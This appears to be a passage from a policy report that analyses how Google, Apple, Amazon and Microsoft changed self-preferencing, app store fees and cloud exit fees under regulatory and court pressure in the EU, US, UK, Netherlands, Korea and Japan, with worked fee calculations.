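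Google's steady proposals and tests suggested that it was responding to scrutiny, but most users still saw the March 2024 version of the page. The theory would predict this gap, because proposals are easy to make and may delay a decision. The gap may also reflect the difficulty of negotiating with groups that wanted different things. Airlines and hotels feared losing direct bookings, while comparison sites wanted more space, and a permanent redesign could have satisfied one group while harming the other.

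### The hotel test of November 2024

Google also ran an experiment to show what stricter compliance would cost. For a short time, users in Germany, Belgium and Estonia who searched for hotels saw neither the usual map nor the hotel results beneath it, only a list of links to websites. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reproduces Google's summary of the results:

- Users were less satisfied, took longer to find hotels and searched more often, and more of them gave up.
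- Traffic to hotels and intermediary sites fell overall.
- Hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic.
- Traffic to intermediary sites stayed largely flat.

These figures are useful evidence about a design in which Google removes its hotel box and gives nobody else an equivalent. They provide little evidence about a page on which several services have equally rich boxes, which the Commission would also have accepted. Google designed the test, chose the measures and summarised the findings.

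Online travel companies complained that Google chose the design to create conflict and a political backlash, according to Skift's *Online Travel to Google* (2024). Skift, a travel industry publication, had obtained a draft letter to the Commission from the Initiative for Neutral Search, a group of about 150 members, mainly vertical search services. Bethell said that a few sites were demanding a ban on anything more sophisticated than a plain blue link, and that Google wanted to measure the effect of such a ban.

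When the test removed Google's hotel box, the intermediary sites that had complained about it gained almost no traffic. If that holds beyond the test, an authority could end the self-preferencing completely without helping the rivals who asked it to act.

### The decision of July 2026

The Commission sent Google its preliminary findings on 19 March 2025. According to Euronews (2025), the main objection was that Google gave its own shopping, hotel and travel offers more prominence than those of third parties. The Commission told Google it could comply by removing functions that go beyond a search engine from the results page, or by giving similar third-party services the same prominence.

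Sixteen months later, on 23 July 2026, the Commission adopted its decision in Case DMA.100193. It found that Google favoured nine services of its own:

- product comparison, including both the paid and the free product boxes
- flights
- trains
- lodging
- local places, such as restaurants
- Google Maps
- translation
- sports information
- games

The 2017 decision had covered only the first of these. The Commission applied the three-part test described in the introduction, and most of the dispute was about the first part, whether each unit was a service distinct from the search engine.

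According to PPC Land, the Commission used two methods to show this. First, it looked at what users could do with a unit besides search. On the lodging unit, for example, they could set the number of guests, filter by features such as location and move around a map.

The other route depends on where the information comes from. The law defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. Google filled its sports panel mostly with data licensed from selected companies, and its programmers wrote the games. The Commission concluded that neither was the output of a search engine. Sites such as the French sports paper L'Équipe, by contrast, appeared as ordinary ranked links.

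Alphabet argued that the Commission needed evidence of how users perceived these units. The Commission replied that it could judge a unit's purpose objectively from its functions. It had no duty to show harm even when it set the fine, because the factors the DMA lists for fines are gravity, duration and recurrence. The gatekeeper must show that its measures are effective.

The Commission went further than the 2017 order on one point. It held that Google does not treat rivals equally if, without justification, they must become its business partners to get the same prominence, because this turns them into suppliers to Google's own service. This criticism could apply to much of the shopping auction, and it makes it harder for Google to comply by inviting rivals into its existing boxes.

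The Commission decided that Alphabet had been at least negligent, since it could not have been unaware that it was in breach. It cited the clear wording of the law, its many exchanges with the company and a submission from June 2024, in which Alphabet had suggested removing designs that seemed to benefit a separate Google service, a change it did not then make. The fine of €460 million was about 0.13% of Alphabet's yearly turnover.

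Alphabet had 60 days from notification to end the breach and explain how it would do so. If the 60 days are counted from the date of adoption, the deadline was 21 September 2026. Alphabet could choose how to comply, but it also had to prevent the conduct from recurring in another form.

In its press release, the European Commission credited Google with "substantial progress towards compliance" because the company had begun testing changes to its free shopping, hotel and flight results. In the decision, the Commission recorded that Google had not altered its measures since March 2024. The two statements are compatible because the decision dealt with the page Google had introduced, while the press release also took account of its tests.

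### The redesign of September 2026

Google introduced the new page across Europe on 8 September 2026, thirteen days before the deadline. Parts of it had appeared by July, when hotel marketing specialists noticed a new module that listed several travel providers, each with its own expandable set of hotels, as shown in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hotel Search Updates In EU Based On DMA*.

*Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, by Foo at Reuters, describes the basic layout. One vertical search service appears at the top of the page, followed by two more with fewer details. A row of hotels, airlines or restaurants comes below them, without features such as real-time prices. Google's algorithm determines the order.

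This is a much larger change in ranking conduct than those of 2017 and March 2024. According to a search specialist quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google replaced its map with hotels beneath it with a module that shows Booking.com, Expedia and others alongside Google. Another specialist found that users could no longer click through from the hotel map to Google Maps. He also saw that the product results included a comparison site that had not supplied the structured data Google normally asks for, which suggests that Google was relaxing at least one of its old conditions.

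Some changes gave rivals more space, while others only took features away from Google. Rental Scale-Up's *DMA Fallout* reports that Google removed its holiday rental unit from European results. In the newsletter's view, only the large comparison sites had reason to be pleased so far. Southern's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (2026) notes that Google also added units for direct suppliers of hotels, flights, transport and products.

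The timing fits the theory well. Google changed little in the 28 months of the breach, then rebuilt its European results pages within seven weeks of an order with a deadline and a potentially large daily penalty. It had been testing new formats long before July, so the earlier investigation was partly responsible. The redesign is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Google said it was making the changes to comply with the DMA and left its pages outside Europe unchanged.

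### Did the new page make search worse?

Google told Reuters that the changes to Search in the EU were the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. Nick Fox, who runs Google Search, repeated the claim in a video interview on 25 September and complained that Europeans could no longer find live flight prices or enter the dates of a trip. *Google drops live prices and trip dates in EU Search* (Rijo, 2026) compares the interview with the record.

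He added that Google had to relax its spam protection. Search Engine Roundtable treats that as a separate change, which Google had made a week before the redesign, so it should not count as a harm caused by ending self-preferencing.

Google's evidence for its claim includes a 2024 hotel test and newer tests with millions of European users. The hotel test measured a plainer page than the one Google introduced in 2026. Google said the newer tests showed a high level of dissatisfaction because people had to retype their queries. That is plausible for users who can no longer pick dates, but Google gave Reuters no figure for how many users were dissatisfied or how dissatisfied they were.

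The third is a figure of 30% for lost bookings. In 2024 Bethell wrote that airlines, hotels and small retailers had reported falls of "as much as 30%" in free clicks leading to direct bookings. By September 2026, according to Foo, Google was speaking of a 30% drop in free direct booking traffic to European businesses. If this is the same figure, the largest reported fall had come to be presented as the general one.

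According to Rijo, critics replied that Google had chosen to remove the features. The Commission's order allowed Google to keep date pickers and live prices if it gave similar services the same prominence, so Google could have complied without removing them.

That option may be harder than it sounds. Google's lodging unit drew its prices partly from data feeds that hotels and comparison sites supplied. To treat sites equally without requiring a partnership, Google would need comparable information from sites that do not send it feeds, or a way for those sites to display their own tools on its page. A company in Google's position also has a political reason to choose the simpler solution, because it can blame the regulator for every missing feature.

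Direct suppliers share part of Google's complaint. In a joint statement on the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups warned that Google's proposals could structurally favour online intermediaries over companies that sell directly (CER, the association of European railways, *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA*, 2026). They welcomed the finding against Google and wanted the remedy to preserve clear prices and the visibility of direct offers. A remedy that puts Booking.com above a hotel's own website can comply with a rule about Google's services and still leave the hotel worse off.

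Google's direct competitors argued that it had changed too little. On 28 September the Initiative for Neutral Search published two pictures of the results for "things to do in Brussels", one from August 2024 and the other from 26 September 2026, five days after the deadline. Both showed Google's own row of travel ads at the top. *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) found the row still there on 30 September. Januschewsky, who runs a communications agency in Austria, thinks Google removes features when it can blame the EU for the loss, and keeps favouring its own services where that earns money.

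One query is weak evidence for so broad a claim, but it suggests that shopping ads are the right place to look. The Commission had praised Google's changes to free results in July and was still assessing its changes to shopping ads. If Google moves its prominence from free boxes to paid ones, that would be displacement. It would matter a great deal to rivals, who might again have to buy places on the page, as they have in the shopping box since 2017.

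### Where the case stood in autumn 2026

The Commission had not publicly accepted the redesign by the end of September 2026. It still had to assess the shopping ads and Google's proposals for content such as sports, and to settle how the decision applies to AI-generated answers. Because the deadline had passed, the Commission could move towards a periodic penalty if it found the new page inadequate.

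Google rejected the findings on the day of the fine and said it was considering an appeal, PPC Land reported. Companies have two months and ten days from notification to appeal, so the deadline for this decision is early October at the earliest. By 29 September Google had appealed against a separate order to share search data with rivals (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)), but nobody had reported an appeal against the search decision. An appeal would not postpone the fine, although Google could provide a bank guarantee instead of paying immediately. It would suspend the search decision's order only if a court agreed.

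## App stores: fees, links and ranking under pressure

Google rebuilt its European search results pages only after an order set a deadline backed by a daily penalty. App stores offer several more tests of whether companies change only under such pressure, because courts and regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia have made similar demands of Apple and Google. Both companies have traditionally taken 30% of what users spend on digital goods inside apps, and authorities have wanted developers to be free to offer other ways to pay. Apple and Google also decide how apps rank in their stores, and Apple changed its rankings in 2019 without an order.

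### Apple's search results in 2019

*How Apple's Apps Topped Rivals in the App Store It Controls*, published by The New York Times in September 2019, drew on six years of search results from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The article reported that a search for "podcast" in the iPhone's App Store in May 2018 returned an ad, then Apple Podcasts, then Apple's Compass and Find My Friends apps. On some days 14 Apple apps came before the first one from another company. Spotify had been the first result for "music" for years until Apple added its own music app to the store in June 2016. By the end of 2018 Spotify was 23rd.

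Apple's executives blamed a feature that sometimes grouped apps by maker. When a search seemed aimed at one company's app, the algorithm added others by that company, so a search for "office" returned a run of Microsoft apps. Apple's engineers added that many people use search to open apps they already have. Apple Music comes preinstalled on iPhones, and the algorithm counted each click to open it from search as a sign of popularity. A ranking rule that looks neutral can therefore favor preinstalled apps.

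Apple removed the grouping in stages as complaints mounted. Spotify complained to the European Commission in March 2019, and by April all but two of Apple's apps had disappeared from the top results for "music". In May the US Supreme Court let a consumer antitrust case over app prices proceed. In July Apple turned the grouping off for all its own apps, and on 12 July many of those apps fell sharply in popular searches. Later that month Apple denied favouring its own apps, according to The Next Web's *Apple denies favoring its own apps in App Store search results* (2019).

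The timing suggests that Apple conceded early to avoid something worse, as the theory predicts. Apple says its engineers noticed the problem themselves and one of them decided to change the algorithm. Its executives insisted that the old results had not been a mistake and said they had chosen to handicap Apple to help other developers. Most of the legal challenges at the time concerned commissions, which weakens the case that scrutiny caused the change, but the "music" results changed so soon after Spotify's complaint that the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

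The concession was also limited. The number of Apple apps at the top of the results fell from four to two for "TV" and from three to one for "maps". On 21 August, Apple's apps still ranked first for 735 of the roughly 60,000 search terms that Sensor Tower tracked.

### What the change did for other developers

Teng (2022), in *Self-Preferencing, Quality Provision, and Welfare in Mobile Application Markets*, a working paper revised in 2023, used the July 2019 change as a natural experiment. The data cover popular apps in the US store from April 2018 to February 2020. For June to November 2019, Teng compared independent apps in the 16 categories where Apple also had apps with those in the 22 categories where it had none.

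Relative to the comparison group, apps that competed with Apple's rose by about 3.6% in search results, gained about 22% in downloads and received about 2% more updates. Their prices and ratings did not change measurably.

The download figure should be treated with caution. The average ranked app was in about 24th place, so a 3.6% gain is less than one position. Downloads also rose before rankings did, and some independent apps fell in the results, which would not have happened if Apple had only stopped favouring itself. Teng therefore warns against treating the change as a clean measure of self-preferencing.

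The comparison group is another weakness, since 16 of its 22 categories are games. Apple launched its own games subscription, Apple Arcade, in September 2019, which may have reduced downloads of other games and so exaggerated the gain elsewhere. The date of the change is also uncertain. Teng puts it on 22 July, ten days after the drops that the New York Times reported, and Apple had already adjusted some searches by then. If the change began earlier, the estimates are too low.

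Teng then built a model to separate favouritism from popularity, because Apple's defence was that people preferred its apps. The model gives each app a ranking score:

score = θ·(1 if Apple owns the app, otherwise 0) + effect of quality + effect of other signals + chance

Teng inferred an app's quality from its downloads, after controlling for price and how easily users could find it. Quality in this sense includes any preference for Apple's products, and the average user would have paid about $5.20 more for an Apple app than for a comparable one. If θ is still above zero after controlling for quality, popularity does not fully explain Apple's rankings.

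Teng estimated θ at 0.64, 1.98 and 1.53 for the three groups of categories with Apple apps. In this kind of model, the odds that an Apple app ranks ahead of an otherwise identical rival are e^θ to 1, or about 1.9 to 1, 7 to 1 and 4.6 to 1 in the three groups. These figures are for July 2019, and Apple's advantage was significantly smaller afterwards.

To find out who had lost, Teng simulated the market in June and July 2019 without self-preferencing:

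| Outcome | Average change without self-preferencing |
|---|---|
| Downloads of an Apple app | −22.6% |
| Downloads of a third-party app | +1.95% |
| Profits of third-party developers | +0.66% |
| Consumer surplus (what users gain beyond what they pay) | +0.28% |

Apple's apps lose heavily in this simulation, but thousands of other apps share the gain, so each gets little. Some developers even update their apps less often because other independent apps take their users.

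The simulation probably understates what Apple's closest rivals lost. Teng's model groups preinstalled apps with the option of downloading nothing, so it measures favouritism only towards Apple's other apps and leaves out the preinstalled Apple Music, Spotify's main rival.

### What a payment link is worth

The disputes over payments are about how much of each sale the developer keeps. Suppose a developer sells a digital item for €10. It can use the store's payment system at the standard 30% fee, or send the buyer to its own website, where a payment processor charges about 3%. The store may also charge a fee on the website sale, which Apple has often set at 27%. With that fee, the developer keeps about €7 either way.

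| Route | Store's fee | Payment processing | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the store at 30% | €3.00 | Included | €7.00 |
| Link with a 27% fee | €2.70 | €0.30 | €7.00 |
| Link with no fee | €0.00 | €0.30 | €9.70 |

With a 27% fee, the developer gains nothing from the link even if every buyer completes the purchase, and some buyers always give up on the way. If one in ten does, the developer averages €6.30 per buyer, compared with about €7 in the store. With no fee, it would make €9.70 per completed purchase, so it could lose more than a quarter of its buyers and still earn more than in the store.

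Small purchases are harder to move to the web because payment processors often charge a fixed fee on top of a percentage. At a common American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a $4.99 purchase costs about 44 cents to process, or 9% of the price. The right to link to web payment can therefore be worth much more to a subscription service than to a maker of cheap games.

### The 15% rate for small developers

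Apple announced in November 2020 that developers earning up to $1 million a year would pay a 15% commission instead of 30%, starting in January 2021. Google followed in July 2021 with a 15% commission on the first $1 million each developer earns per year. No authority had ordered either cut. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had sued both companies in August 2020, and a US House committee had published a critical report on large platforms that October.

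Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, testified in May 2021 that the main motive for the fee cut was to help small businesses in the pandemic, though he acknowledged having the lawsuits in mind. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that the cut seemed to result from the pressure of investigations and lawsuits, not from competition.

Sensor Tower estimated that about 98% of the developers who paid commission would qualify for the cut, but that they brought in less than 5% of the App Store's revenue. By that estimate, halving their rate cost Apple less than about 2.5% of its commission income. Large critics such as Epic and Spotify earned too much to qualify, and both kept challenging Apple.

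In an August 2021 settlement with US developers, Apple agreed to keep the 15% programme for at least three years and to keep basing search results on objective factors such as downloads and ratings.

### Dating apps in the Netherlands

In August 2021 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, ordered Apple to change three conditions for dating apps. Apple required them to use its payment system, forbade them to mention other ways to pay, and charged a commission of 30%, or 15% for smaller providers. Apple challenged the order in court, and in December a judge upheld the first two parts and suspended the part on commission. If Apple did not comply, it would owe €5 million a week, up to €50 million.

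Apple announced changes on 15 January 2022, and ACM rejected them as inadequate and demanded the first €5 million. Apple then told dating companies to build a separate app for the Dutch store if they wanted other payment methods. In February, ACM called that condition unnecessary and unreasonable. Apple planned to charge 27% on payments it did not process, so a dating app would have gained nothing by switching.

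The penalties ran for ten weeks and reached the maximum in late March, when Apple made an offer that ACM welcomed. In June ACM accepted that Apple complied. The weekly payments alone probably did not persuade Apple, since €5 million was less than 0.1% of its weekly turnover. However, ACM had warned that it could impose a new order, possibly with higher penalties, which would have been a bigger threat than the last weekly payment.

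The dispute over Apple's commission has lasted much longer. In June 2025 a Rotterdam court upheld nearly all of the 2021 decision, refused to refund the €50 million and lifted the suspension. Apple then had six weeks to change its commission or face another €5 million a week. ACM postponed that deadline to April 2026 to avoid holding talks in parallel with the European Commission, which was already discussing fees with Apple. It has since postponed enforcement again, until six weeks after the highest Dutch administrative court rules on Apple's appeal. More than five years after the order, dating apps can use other payment systems, but Apple has not had to obey the part that concerns its commission.

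### South Korea's payments law

In August 2021, South Korea became the first country to pass a law to stop large app stores from forcing developers to use the store's own payment system. The law, an amendment to the Telecommunications Business Act, did not limit what the stores could charge.

Google soon let developers offer another payment method in their apps and cut its commission from 30% to 26% when customers used it. Apple did the same in June 2022. A developer that paid more than 4% to process payments was worse off than before. With 3% processing, it kept €7.10 of a €10 sale, ten cents more than under the 30% commission.

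In October 2023 the Korean regulator proposed fining Apple and Google a total of about 68 billion won (roughly $50 million), but it had not finalized the fines by mid-2025. The companies had complied quickly because a statute required them to, and the fee let them keep almost all of their income.

### Epic v. Apple, from injunction to contempt

In the American case, a judge ordered Apple to hand over internal documents that show this strategy. Epic lost all of its antitrust claims in 2021, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple's anti-steering rules broke California's unfair competition law. Her injunction, which did not mention commissions, barred Apple from prohibiting buttons, links or other messages that direct customers to other ways to pay. Appeals delayed it until January 2024.

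According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), Apple compared two plans in May 2023. Under one, it would charge no commission but restrict the wording, appearance and placement of links. Under the other, it would lift most of those restrictions and charge a 27% commission. After studying how each plan would affect its revenue, Apple combined the 27% commission with the restrictions.

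Apple had taken 3% off its usual commission to reflect the cost of processing payments, knowing that developers would pay more than that. It had also studied "breakage", its word for customers who give up between the app and the website, and had worked out the point at which links would cost developers more than they saved. Its rules made breakage likely:

- Developers could show a link only once, in plain text and in one of five approved wordings.
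- They could not put it on a page where users were buying through Apple.
- The link could not log customers in to their accounts on the website.
- Each tap opened a warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web.

The plan took effect on 16 January 2024. At a hearing that May, Apple had no evidence that any large developer was willing to use links on these terms.

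On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt for disobeying her order. She found that Apple had hidden how it reached its decision, and that the consultant's report it used to justify the 27% commission was a sham because Apple had picked the rate months before the report's date. She barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases made outside apps, lifted the design rules and referred the company to prosecutors for a possible criminal investigation.

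Apple changed its US rules the next day, and its fee on linked purchases fell from 27% to zero. The cause is clearer here than in most of these cases, because the change came overnight and applied only in the United States. For the previous fifteen months, Apple had allowed links but made them useless.

### The fight over a fair fee

In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding. Smith compared Apple's fee to the tax Maryland imposed on the Bank of the United States to drive it out of the state, and reasoned that a commission can be high enough to effectively prohibit the transactions it applies to. But the court also ruled that permanently banning all commission went too far as a contempt sanction.

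Apple may recover only those costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to link customers to outside payments, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reports that Apple is also entitled to some compensation for intellectual property that linked purchases use directly. Apple cannot charge anything until the district court approves a rate.

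In August 2026 Apple proposed charging 15% on external purchases in standard apps, 10% on subscription renewals and for members of its partner programmes, and 5% for small developers. A fee covering only the direct cost of links would be zero, according to coverage collected by Tsai (2026) in *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee*. Apple objects that a zero fee would ignore the value it provides to developers. It also points out that Google Play charges 20% on linked purchases in standard apps and that Epic accepted Google's rates, as reported by Сизов (2026) in *Apple хоче стягувати 15% з покупок, що здійснені поза App Store*.

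On a €10 sale through a link, a 15% fee would leave the developer €8.20 after processing, compared with €9.70 through a link today and €7.00 in the store. The developer could then lose up to about 15% of its buyers by using the link and still earn as much as in the store. A small developer selling a $4.99 item would keep about $4.30 through a link with a 5% fee and $4.24 in the store, so losing even a few sales would wipe out the difference.

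The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, and will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. The question is whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that never mentioned the conduct (Indie Tooling, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*, 2026). Apple (2026) argues that contempt requires clear notice of exactly what an order forbids. Utah and 31 other states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support Epic (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

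The outcome of the dispute between Apple and Epic will affect how easily companies can avoid conduct remedies. If Apple wins, it will still have to allow links, but it will have more room to charge for them, and judges will have to anticipate every way around an order when they write it. The appeals court thought this would lead to an endless series of new plans and new injunctions. If Epic wins, the district court will still have to set a fee, and the two sides still disagree about the documents it needs to do so.

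### The European fines

European authorities had pursued Apple over steering since Spotify's complaint in 2019. In March 2024 the European Commission fined the company more than €1.8 billion for stopping music services from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Days later the DMA's duties took effect, including Article 5(4), which lets developers promote outside offers free of charge.

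Apple again responded first with a fee, offering European developers terms in August 2024 that allowed links in return for up to 25% of the resulting sales. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaching the article and gave it 60 days to comply. As the deadline expired at the end of June, Apple reduced the maximum fee to 20%. A developer paying that rate keeps €7.70 of a €10 sale after payment processing, 70 cents more than it would in the App Store at a 30% commission.

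Apple appealed the decision in July 2025 and kept negotiating with the Commission over whether the new fees comply. The deadline prompted Apple to change its fees quickly, as a deadline later prompted Google to change Search, but Apple gave up only part of the fee.

Google faced similar charges over its Play store in a case the Commission opened in March 2024. The Commission fined it €430 million on 23 July 2026, the same day as the search decision. Google had prevented developers from freely promoting offers and making sales elsewhere, including in other app stores. The Commission accepted that Google may charge for helping a developer win a new customer through the store, but objected to the size of the fees and how long Google kept collecting them afterwards.

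The Commission therefore reads "free of charge" less strictly than the words suggest. The dispute is about how much a store may charge and for how long. Google had introduced new terms before the decision, which the Commission called good progress. It said it would assess them against its order, which gave Google 60 days to comply.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's Fair Trade Commission closed an investigation in September 2021 after Apple promised to let "reader" apps, which provide content such as music, books or video, link to their own websites. Apple applied that change worldwide. In June 2024, Japan's parliament passed a law on smartphone software that took full effect on 18 December 2025. It requires Apple and Google to allow other payment methods and rival app stores, and carries penalties of 20% of the relevant Japanese turnover.

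Apple announced its Japanese terms the day before the law took effect. It cut the standard commission on purchases through its own payment system from 30% to 26% and set a 15% fee on purchases through web links, the same rate it later proposed in the United States. After 3% for payment processing, a developer keeps €8.20 of a €10 sale through a link, compared with €7.40 in the store. This is a larger gain than Korean developers got in 2022, and Apple conceded it without being fined.

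In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority addressed rankings and app review before fees. It designated Apple and Google under its new regime for large platforms in October 2025. In February 2026 it announced commitments in which both companies promised to review and rank apps fairly, objectively and transparently, and not to discriminate against apps that compete with their own. They also promised to protect information developers submit during review. The authority accepted these commitments instead of imposing formal requirements, but kept the option of imposing them later.

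The British commitments cover the kind of conduct that Apple changed in 2019, but outsiders cannot easily check whether Apple is keeping them. Apple told the New York Times in 2019 that it kept no record of past search results. Its algorithm used 42 signals, which its engineers would not describe in detail for fear of helping fraudsters. Data on rejected apps and review times could show whether reviews had become faster, but only a study like Teng's could show whether rankings favoured Apple's own apps after controlling for app quality.

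### Who kept the savings

Lower fees can benefit developers, their customers or both. Apple paid the consulting firm Analysis Group to study prices in Europe after developers moved to Apple's lower DMA rates. The study, published in November 2025, found that developers had kept or raised prices on about nine in ten products, although their commissions had fallen by around ten percentage points. Analysis Group also wrote the report on commissions that Gonzalez Rogers called a sham.

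The result is still plausible because developers often charge the same price in many countries and change it rarely, so a lower fee in one region may take years to affect prices. It also partly supports the developers' complaint, since they kept money that Apple would otherwise have taken. But it weakens the claim that lower commissions quickly make apps cheaper. The European consumer organisation BEUC made a cautious version of that claim about Google, saying in *European Commission is right to prevent Google's anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026) that Play store fees may have raised subscription prices.

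A link gives developers a stronger reason to cut prices than a lower commission does, because they have to persuade customers to leave the store. If a developer keeps €7.00 of a €10 sale in the store and €9.70 through a link, it can cut the price on its website to €8.50 and keep about €8.25, which is still more than it keeps in the store. If the store added a 27% fee on linked sales, the developer would keep only €5.95 at that price and would have no reason to offer the discount.

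## Cloud services: exit fees, software licences and bundling under pressure

Apple let developers use outside payment systems but charged a 27% fee that left them no reason to switch. Cloud providers can keep customers in much the same way, by making rivals' services expensive to use. Most cloud disputes therefore concern the terms of access rather than rankings.

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services that year. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, according to the CMA's *Summary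 of final decision* (2025).

### How a cloud provider can favour itself

Cloud providers charge egress fees only on data that leaves their cloud or region, and moving data between a provider's own services in the same region is usually free. A customer who stores data with Amazon therefore pays a fee to analyse it with a Google tool, but usually not with an Amazon tool in the same region.

Microsoft is the main example of a provider whose software can cost more on rival clouds. Many companies depend on its Windows Server operating system and SQL Server database.

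Providers can also bundle products. Microsoft used to include Teams, its chat and video-call program, in its Office packages. An Office customer who preferred Slack or Zoom had to pay extra for it.

### What it costs to take data out

Suppose a company stores 100 terabytes with Amazon and moves all of it to a rival within a month. At Amazon's 2024 list prices for its US East region, the bill is:

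| Part of the data | Price per gigabyte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 TB | $0.09 | $922 |
| Next 40 TB | $0.085 | $3,482 |
| Last 50 TB | $0.07 | $3,584 |
| Total | | $7,988 |

A free monthly allowance of 100 gigabytes takes about $9 off. Storing the same data costs about $2,300 a month, so leaving costs about as much as three and a half months of storage.

If the company keeps its data with Amazon but analyses it on Google's cloud, sending one terabyte a day, it pays about $2,650 a month, or nearly $32,000 a year. Dropping the fee for customers who leave would save it about $8,000 once, a quarter of what it pays each year to move data between the two clouds.

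### Why the three largest providers dropped exit fees in 2024

The three largest providers all dropped their fees for departing customers within nine weeks. The dates come mainly from the CMA's *Appendix N*, a part of its inquiry report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2023 | The communications regulator Ofcom refers the UK cloud market to the CMA |
| 11 January 2024 | The EU Data Act enters into force, and Google drops exit fees worldwide |
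| 5 March 2024 | Amazon does the same |
| 13 March 2024 | Microsoft does the same |
| 4 April 2024 | Civo, a small British provider, abolishes all its egress fees |

The EU Data Act, a law on access to data, also covers switching between cloud providers. Since January 2024 it has limited switching charges to the provider's direct costs, and it bans them from 12 January 2027.

The Act best explains the timing. Google made its announcement on the day the Act entered into force, and Microsoft told the CMA that it had introduced its programme in response to the Act. But the Act required much less than the three companies offered. They could have charged EU customers at cost for three more years and left other customers' fees unchanged, as IBM planned to do.

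One reason to waive exit fees worldwide may have been convenience, since Microsoft told the CMA that it was difficult to determine which customers counted as European. The waiver was also likely to be cheap because so few customers leave.

Competition may explain why Amazon followed Google after only eight weeks, and Microsoft eight days after Amazon. Google had the smallest share of the three, so it stood to win more customers than it lost if switching became easier. However, Amazon and Microsoft may just have taken longer to respond to the same law. Google also stood to gain from lower fees for everyday transfers between clouds, but none of the three dropped those fees in 2024, and none matched Civo.

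The British inquiry probably mattered least at this stage. Ofcom had criticised egress fees when it referred the market to the CMA, as Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* recounts, so the companies knew the fees were under examination. But the companies also dropped the fees in countries with no such inquiry, and the CMA was still a year from its provisional findings.

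### What the free exits left out

The 2024 programmes were narrower than the announcements suggested. Their standard terms covered the following uses:

| Use | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving completely | Free | Free | Free |
| Moving one service to a rival | Free | Free | Charged |
| Running two clouds during a move | Credit may cover only one transfer of the data | Credit may cover only one transfer of the data | Free if leaving completely |
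| Using several clouds permanently | Charged | Charged | Charged |

Customers also had to apply in advance and finish within 60 days. Microsoft refunded the fees only after a customer had moved its data, cancelled all its Azure subscriptions and made a second request.

Sixty days was too short for many customers. A large supermarket told the CMA that even its simplest workloads (programs and their data) would take more than a month to move, and that the most complex would take over a year. A financial institution estimated that a switch would take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees.

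Few customers used the programmes. Amazon and Microsoft argued that this showed exit fees had never been much of an obstacle. The CMA considered the evidence inconclusive, because customers might not know about the programmes, might not qualify, or might face technical problems that free transfers could not solve. It added that easier switching could put pressure on providers even if few customers left.

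Low use makes sense if engineering work is the larger obstacle. For the financial institution, a year of work by 1,000 people would cost far more than moving its data. The companies' argument is weaker for small customers and those that mainly store data, because the CMA found that these customers' egress fees were highest relative to their spending. The CMA's point about competitive pressure is plausible, but testing it would require price data, and no published study appears to have measured how prices responded to the free exits.

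### A comparison between the EU and the UK

Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act has limited the fee for transfers between clouds to the provider's costs when a customer uses several at once. The UK had no such law, so it offers a rough comparison.

In the EU, where the law required lower fees, Amazon's pricing page offered reduced rates by May 2025 to customers who asked for them. Amazon did not promise UK customers transfers at cost until 31 March 2026, after talks with the CMA.

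Microsoft capped these fees at cost in the EU and the UK in September 2025, and Google made such transfers free for customers in both. The CMA had recommended a formal investigation of Microsoft's cloud that July, which gave Microsoft a reason to include British customers. The recommendation did not target Google, which had its own commercial reason to make combining clouds cheaper.

### The British bargain of March 2026

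The CMA's inquiry group had recommended investigating both Amazon and Microsoft with a view to giving them *strategic market status*, the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation. The CMA's board decided against this in March 2026 and accepted voluntary changes instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Customers have 180 days to move their data free of charge. Amazon had previously allowed 90 days and Microsoft 60.
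- Microsoft's free transfers also cover customers who move only one service.
- Both companies charge UK customers no more than cost for transfers between clouds in everyday use.
- Both write these terms into customers' contracts.
- Both build direct connections between their data centres and those of rivals.

Amazon and Microsoft conceded early to avoid a formal case, as the theory predicts. AWS's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) calls its new contract terms a "direct result" of its talks with the CMA, and Microsoft presented its extra changes as a response to the CMA's concerns. Companies have an incentive to flatter a regulator during negotiations, but the terms apply specifically to UK customers, which supports Amazon and Microsoft's account. The law firm Steptoe's commentary, *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, describes the settlement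 as exceptional.

The main objection is that the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise, although it can still open a formal investigation, and customers can hold their provider to the new contract terms. Simon Hansford of Civo, which competes with both Microsoft and Amazon, warned that such commitments are difficult to enforce, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Civo's chief executive, Mark Boost, predicted that they would have no real impact, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*.

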